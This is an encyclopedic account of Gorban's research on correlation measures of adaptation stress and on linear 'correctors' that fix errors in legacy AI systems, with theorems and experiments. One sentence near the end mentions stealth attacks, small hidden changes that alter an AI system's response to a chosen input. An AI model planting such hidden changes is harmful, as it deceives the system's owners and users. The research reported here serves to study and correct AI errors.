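In the 1980s, Gorban and his medical colleagues studied adaptation to the Siberian north by looking at how closely different blood measurements varied together across a population, because averages were often uninformative. For every pair of measurements, they calculated the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that is near zero when the two have no straight-line relationship. They then added up the absolute values that exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5, and called the total G.

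The first study, published in 1987, compared newborn babies in the temperate part of Siberia with babies of the same ethnic origin in a Far North city, whose parents had moved there. Nurses took blood samples on summer mornings, before the babies were fed, and the samples were tested for eight types of fat. The data for the first three days of life covered 123 babies from the temperate zone and 100 from the north. The northern babies showed stronger correlations, and the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, rose with G.

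In *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009) describe a later study of adults who had moved north six months earlier, comparing 54 who had fallen ill while adapting with 98 who had not. For six enzymes in white blood cells, G was 5.81 in the first group and 1.36 in the second, out of a possible 15. The total variance, after scaling each enzyme to the same average, was 1.204 in the first group and 0.388 in the second. The difference is large, but the samples were taken after the illnesses, so the comparison cannot show that correlations give early warning.

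The group also found the pattern in plants. Scots pines downwind of a power station had almost the same average content of one class of compounds as trees in cleaner air, but a much higher G (17.29 against 3.79). However, with only ten trees in each sample, two unrelated measurements will have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value about one time in seven.

Gorban explained the pattern with an idea from Hans Selye, the physiologist who pioneered the biological study of stress. In 1938 Selye proposed that an organism has a limited store of "adaptation energy". In Gorban's model, an organism with enough of this energy uses it against whatever threatens it most, until several threats matter about equally. Individuals then vary for different reasons, so correlations between their measurements are low. Under a heavy load, the same threat matters most for everyone, and their measurements become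 more strongly correlated.

The pattern does not require adaptation energy, because any shared influence that grows stronger will raise both the variance of the measurements and the correlation between them. Suppose each measurement is the sum of a shared influence with variance C and an independent part with variance 1. Each measurement then has variance C + 1, and the correlation between any two is C/(C + 1). If C rises from 0.25 to 4, the variance rises from 1.25 to 5 and the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8.

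The model also predicts the opposite pattern when harmful factors strongly amplify one another, so it is hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which kind of factors they are studying. Correlations can also fall as organisms approach death. In a study of more than 100 heart-attack patients over ten days, average measurements did not differ significantly between survivors and those who died. But correlations rose steadily among the survivors and stayed low, apart from a brief peak, among those who died. A low G can therefore mean good health or extreme danger, and a doctor would need to look at the variance as well.

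Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina applied the method to 30 of the largest companies on the London stock market from January 2006 to November 2008. They calculated correlations between the companies' daily share returns over periods of 20 trading days. These correlations rose when the FTSE 100 index fell, and dropped when it recovered, but gave no advance warning. Correlations between different days tended to rise about two weeks before a fall, though not before every fall. At the end of 2008 the variance was extremely high but correlations had risen only modestly, so the three suspected that the market was heading for something worse than an ordinary crisis. The index fell further until March 2009 and then recovered strongly.

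Others had already found rising correlations in financial crises. In 1995, François Longin and Bruno Solnik reported changing correlations among seven national stock markets, apparently without knowing of the Siberian work. A later study of 19 public fears in Ukraine found that the total correlation between them rose by about 64% and their variance by 29% in the years before the crisis of 2014.

In 2009 Gorban and his co-authors called the effect universal for groups of similar, adaptable systems under stress. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) includes a clear exception. Among 100 selected genes in muscle tissue, there were 85 strong correlations in 22 children with early-stage Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against 133 in a comparison group of 14. Correlations did increase in a small set of genes involved in muscle development, and the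 review attributes the exception to the choice of genes. That may be right, but choosing the genes after seeing the data makes it too easy to find support for the rule.

*Physics of Life Reviews* published twelve comments on the review, and Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues replied to them in *It is Useful to Analyze Correlation Graphs* (2022). Claudio Franceschi, an expert on ageing, objected that the approach assumes that cells are basically alike, although they differ more and more with age. Gorban and his colleagues answered that the method needs the same measurements for each individual, but the individuals do not have to be similar.

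Exercise specialists pointed out that Selye's original idea cannot explain training, which enables the body to bear a greater load. Gorban and his colleagues agreed. They had already added an "adaptation entropy" to their model, a logarithmic measure of how much training changes the load a body can bear. They claimed only qualitative agreement with the evidence and said detailed tests were still needed.

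In *Adaptation through the lense of single-cell multi-omics data*, Zinovyev (2021) was sympathetic but found G hard to interpret for single cells. The data are noisy and have many missing values, and the usual corrections change the correlations. Cells also divide during an experiment, so a change in the population may come from the survival of certain cells rather than from adaptation within each one. His group had found stronger correlations among cell-cycle genes in slowly dividing cells, which could look like a response to stress. In their reply, Gorban and colleagues accepted that researchers must separate the cell cycle from other changes and pointed to methods for doing so.

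The most basic disagreement was about why correlations rise. Bizzarri and Pontecorvi (2021), in *Critical transition across the Waddington landscape as an interpretative model*, describe adaptation as a passage between stable states. Rui Liu, Kazuyuki Aihara and Luonan Chen likewise attributed the rise to an approaching bifurcation, the kind of sudden change that Gorban had studied in his 1980 thesis. He and his co-authors replied that nobody had observed the hidden system that was supposed to undergo the change, so the explanation remained "a useful metaphor". They conceded that nobody could measure adaptation energy directly either. They also thought the two explanations were compatible, because a single variable often governs a complex system near a bifurcation.

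## Correcting the errors of AI systems with Ivan Tyukin

Gorban retrained neural networks after pruning them, but from about 2016 he worked on legacy AI systems, which are already in use and which their owners do not want to retrain. His main collaborator was Ivan Tyukin, then a mathematician at Leicester. Tyukin's papers from those years also list affiliations with the St Petersburg State Electrotechnical University and Lobachevsky University, and in 2021 with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. By 2024 he was in the mathematics department of King's College London.

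Gorban held that systems trained on examples will always make some errors. In a statement on megagrant.ru, the website of a Russian state grant programme, he called errors "the price of robustness, universality, intuition" and compared them to the human factor. He also thought that owners could rarely retrain a large system every time it made an error. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and needs all the old training data to preserve the system's skills. Even then, it may introduce new errors, and nobody knows in advance how likely that is.

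### How a corrector works

Gorban and Tyukin's alternative was a corrector, a small external device that recognises when a legacy AI system is likely to err and changes the system's decision. To build one, an engineer records the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs for many cases. Each case becomes a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Someone must also identify the errors by inspecting the cases, comparing the system's answers with those of another system or waiting for the consequences.

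A program then fits Fisher's discriminant, a simple linear rule that separates two groups of data points by a flat boundary. For a single error x, the weights of the signals are

w = S⁻¹(x − m).

Here m is the average normal case, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each signal varies among the normal cases and how the signals vary together. To compute the score of any case z, w · (z − m), the program multiplies each signal's difference from the average by its weight and adds up the results. If the score is above a chosen fraction α of the error's own score, the case lies on the error side of the boundary and the corrector changes the decision, for example from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Otherwise, the original decision stands.

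For example, suppose a system has two uncorrelated signals with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, and it makes an error at (2, 2). Dividing each of the error's coordinates by that signal's variance gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/1 = 2, so the signal that normally varies more counts for less. The error scores 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5, and with α = 0.8 the boundary is 0.8 × 5 = 4. A normal case at (3, 0.5) scores 2.5, so the corrector leaves the system's decision unchanged. A normal case at (4, 2) scores 6, so the corrector would change a correct answer.

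The owner can remove a corrector at any time and get the old system back. To fix more errors, an engineer can treat the system and its corrector as a new legacy system and add another corrector to it.

### Why high dimension helps

Damage like that at (4, 2) is common with two signals, but Gorban and Tyukin found that it becomes very rare with many independent signals. A stochastic separation theorem states that, under certain conditions, a linear rule in high dimension can almost always separate a random point from a very large set.

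Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved this for two kinds of data: points spread evenly through a ball, and points in a cube whose coordinates are independent. For M random points in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, they showed that a simple rule of Fisher's type separates every point from all the others with a probability of at least

1 − Mrⁿ − ½M(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2),

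where r can be any number between 0 and 1. The first term subtracted limits the chance that some point lies within a distance r of the centre. The other limits the chance that some point lies in the cap that the boundary for another point cuts off the ball. Both terms shrink exponentially as n grows. In dimension 100, with r about 0.71, the probability is above 99% for 2.7 million points.

A corrector needs less than this, because it only has to separate an error from the normal cases. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, derived a simpler bound for this task. Suppose that the program has shifted and rescaled the signals so that their average is zero and S drops out of the formula, and that all the points lie in a ball of radius 1. The rule fails to separate the error x from a data point y if

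x · y > α(x · x),

which is the same as

|x − y/(2α)| < |y|/(2α).

The error must therefore lie in a smaller ball, with a radius of at most 1/(2α). Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so the smaller ball holds at most 1/(2α)ⁿ of the total volume. There is one such ball for each of the M data points. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the large ball, the probability of failure is at most

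M/(2α)ⁿ

for a threshold α between ½ and 1.

With α = 0.8, each smaller ball has a radius of at most 0.625. In two dimensions it fills at most 39% of the available space, but in 100 dimensions it fills at most a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻²¹. For a billion data points, the bound is therefore about 4 × 10⁻¹² in 100 dimensions and 6% in 50 dimensions. In 10 dimensions it is far above 1, so it gives no information.

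The data points can lie anywhere within the ball, as the bound requires only the error to be random. This helps in practice because real streams of data seldom come from one fixed distribution, a point for which Gorban and his co-authors thanked the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

Others had already discovered that large random sets are separable. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved a version for points in a ball in 1988, and David Donoho and Jared Tanner described the effect in 2009 as one of the surprises of high dimension. Gorban and Tyukin added that Fisher's explicit formula is enough to separate such sets, so a computer doesn't have to search for a boundary step by step, which can be slow for large data sets.

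The same geometry limits what a corrector can learn from one example, so it can catch new errors only if they resemble old ones. If the next error were another random point in the ball, it would almost certainly fall on the normal side too, and the corrector would miss it.

### The dimension of real data

Bogdan Grechuk, another Leicester mathematician, helped extend the theorems beyond evenly spread points. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) state two general conditions in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. Extreme values must be rare enough (no "heavy tails"), and no region of very small volume may hold much of the probability. Lobachevsky University (2024) gives the same two conditions as a rule of thumb in its slides on correctors.

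The second condition allows the data to be distributed very unevenly. In one example in dimension 100, the probability density may be up to 3 × 10¹² times that of an even distribution in some places, and Fisher's rule with α = 0.8 still separates a random point from about 828,000 others with a probability of 99%. In dimension 50, where the example allows a density of up to 1.7 million times that of an even distribution, the guarantee covers only 91 points, and in dimension 10 it covers none.

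These figures refer to the dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of recorded signals. In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues tested 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. A neural network had turned each photograph into 128 numbers. They removed the directions with little variation, which left 57. The photographs were about as easy to separate as points spread evenly over a sphere in 14 to 27 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on whether pictures of the same person counted. In 20 dimensions, the bound for a ball guarantees 99% separation from only about 120 points.

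The photographs were easier to separate than that bound suggests. With α = 0.8, Fisher's rule failed to separate 4,058 of them from at least one other photograph, but only 55 from a photograph of someone else. Most failures were therefore between pictures of the same person, which is encouraging because a corrector should recognise an error that recurs in a slightly different form. The test also revealed two pairs of identical photographs labelled with different names. The results suggest that engineers should measure how separable their data are, since neither the number of signals nor the theoretical bound is a reliable guide.

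Many real data sets also consist of dense clusters, which can violate the condition on small regions. In their 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues proved new theorems for clustered data and proposed handling it with systems of several correctors. They tested these systems on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, to correct a network's errors and to teach it new classes of objects.

### The pedestrian experiments

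The main early test used a neural network that detects pedestrians in video. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) trained the network on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. It classified all of them correctly but still raised false alarms on other material. For each detection, the researchers recorded 4,096 signals from one of the network's last layers and built correctors to remove the false alarms.

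Their simplest corrector ignored how much the signals vary. It removed the one false alarm it was built for, but in 25 trials it also rejected an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 correct detections, or about 2,400. Fisher's discriminant, using only 50 combinations of the original signals, removed each of 25 false alarms, one at a time, without losing any correct detections. When a single discriminant had to remove all 25 at once, 50 combinations were not enough, but with more than 87 it again lost no correct detections. This agrees with the theory that separation is easier in higher dimensions, but the researchers checked for lost detections only on images the network was trained on.

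They then used new video from the streets of Nottingham, in which the network made 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. Fisher's discriminant could remove single false alarms without harm. The more false alarms they built it on, the more correct detections it rejected. It also removed many more false alarms than it was built on, which is good evidence that the network's errors resembled one another.

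The best-known result came from a support vector machine, another kind of linear rule, which removed 13 false alarms from the Nottingham video without losing any correct detections. Like Fisher's discriminant, it is a single weighted sum with a threshold, so both count as "one-neuron" correctors. But a computer has to find its weights by repeated adjustment, so it loses some of the speed and simplicity that made these correctors attractive.

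The researchers also used support vector machines on two public test videos:

| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Correct detections before | Correct detections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

The INRIA result is excellent. In the ETH video, however, the corrector removed nine false alarms but also 118 correct detections, and in a car a missed pedestrian is usually worse than a false alarm. The researchers trained a new corrector for each video, so the zeros in the table show that a linear rule can remove known errors, which is easier than preventing errors in unchecked video.

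Tyukin, Gorban and two colleagues later used correctors to pass skills from one AI system to another. A "teacher" system and a "student" system label the same set of cases. Where they disagree, a program builds correctors for the student, usually one for each cluster of similar errors. No person has to label the cases, but the student also picks up the teacher's mistakes.

### Guarantees without high dimension

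Tyukin and Gorban later dropped the requirement of high dimension. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes a corrector that only accepts or rejects a system's answer. A person or another system can then handle the rejected cases.

The method gives each case a score and sets a threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the known errors falls on the reject side. If there are K known errors, the corrector will reject a new error with a probability of at least

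(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Kε²)),

where ε is whatever number between 0 and 1 gives the highest value. The formula allows for the possibility that the known errors are not quite typical. It works for any distribution, as long as the cases are independent and come from the same source as future ones. With Δ = 0.96 and 1,562 known errors, the guarantee is about 91%. With Δ = 0.78 and only 45, it is about 54%. A similar formula limits how often the corrector rejects correct answers.

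The researchers tested the method with Leicester archaeologists on photographs of broken Roman pottery. A neural network had to assign each piece to one of five types of vessel, and it got only about 42% of 887 test images right. The corrector rejected 730 of the network's answers, and of the 157 it accepted, 108 (69%) were right. The corrector caught about nine in ten errors but also rejected roughly 70% of the correct answers. It could still be useful if an archaeologist has time to check the rejected pieces, but it saves much less work than one would expect from the higher accuracy.

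For two types of vessel, the corrector accepted 58% and 73% of the errors in the test, above the theoretical limits of 39% and 46%. The researchers attributed this to the small number of errors, 12 for the first type and 15 for the second. Chance could easily explain the 58%, but it is a weaker explanation for the 73%, since a true rate of 46% would produce a result that high only about 3% of the time. Another possible cause is that the researchers used the same images to choose the scores and to set the thresholds, although the theorem requires separate data. They acknowledged this departure and blamed a shortage of labelled images.

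In the journal article *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (2024), Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues developed the approach with new upper and lower bounds on the probability of errors in the corrected system. The system's owner can use these bounds to decide when the system should abstain from an unsafe classification.

Tyukin, Gorban and the mathematician Desmond Higham found that systems that can be corrected in this way are also vulnerable to stealth attacks, which are small hidden changes that alter a system's response to a chosen input and leave its other behaviour almost unchanged.

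### The Nizhny Novgorod laboratory and public views

Much of this research took place while Gorban led his megagrant laboratory at Lobachevsky University from 2018 to 2022. The laboratory aimed to develop networks of AI systems for data with up to tens of thousands of dimensions. By November 2022, according to megagrant.ru, it had 67 staff, 65 scientific publications and 11 items of intellectual property. Its publications covered correctors as well as Gorban's research on adaptation and single cells. The patents listed among its main results had more specific uses, including measuring the heart, detecting post-COVID conditions from heart rhythms and refuelling drones automatically.

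Gorban also gave public lectures in Russia on AI. In April 2019 he spoke at the Institute of Applied Physics about current developments and the obstacles to creating AI. His August 2020 lecture, "The human and artificial intelligence — the birth of a centaur", drew more than 300,000 viewers online. The "centaur" is a human and an AI system working as a team. In 2021 he advised the organisers of a Go match between such teams at the World Amateur Go Championship. His lectures that year included "Quo Vadis, AI?" and "Data-driven artificial intelligence: working on errors", and he also spoke about the effect of digital technology on jobs and education.

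In 1998 Gorban expected neural networks to give people new, readable knowledge. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin conceded that this would probably not happen, because most customers want "one button solutions" and care little about gaining knowledge. They proposed large communities of AI systems that would divide up tasks, answer the questions they were most confident about and correct one another.

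They thought human participation in these communities "should be minimized", but they saw a danger that the systems would share the same error or fail to notice a change in the world. An "ultimate auditor" was meant to guard against this. It could be a person, a special AI system or feedback from real life. Real-life feedback arrives only after a decision has had consequences, so it offers little protection where a single error can do serious harm.

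Gorban was more worried about errors by 2021. With Grechuk, Tyukin and two other colleagues, he warned that AI errors can be dangerous, that their types are often unpredictable and that it is usually unclear who is responsible for them. They also thought that statistical estimates of error rates could not be trusted in real life, because the world does not behave like a fixed random sample. If nobody solved the problem, they wrote, "a new AI winter will come", a collapse of interest and funding like those of earlier decades. So far they have been wrong, since AI systems still make errors but investment in them has grown enormously.
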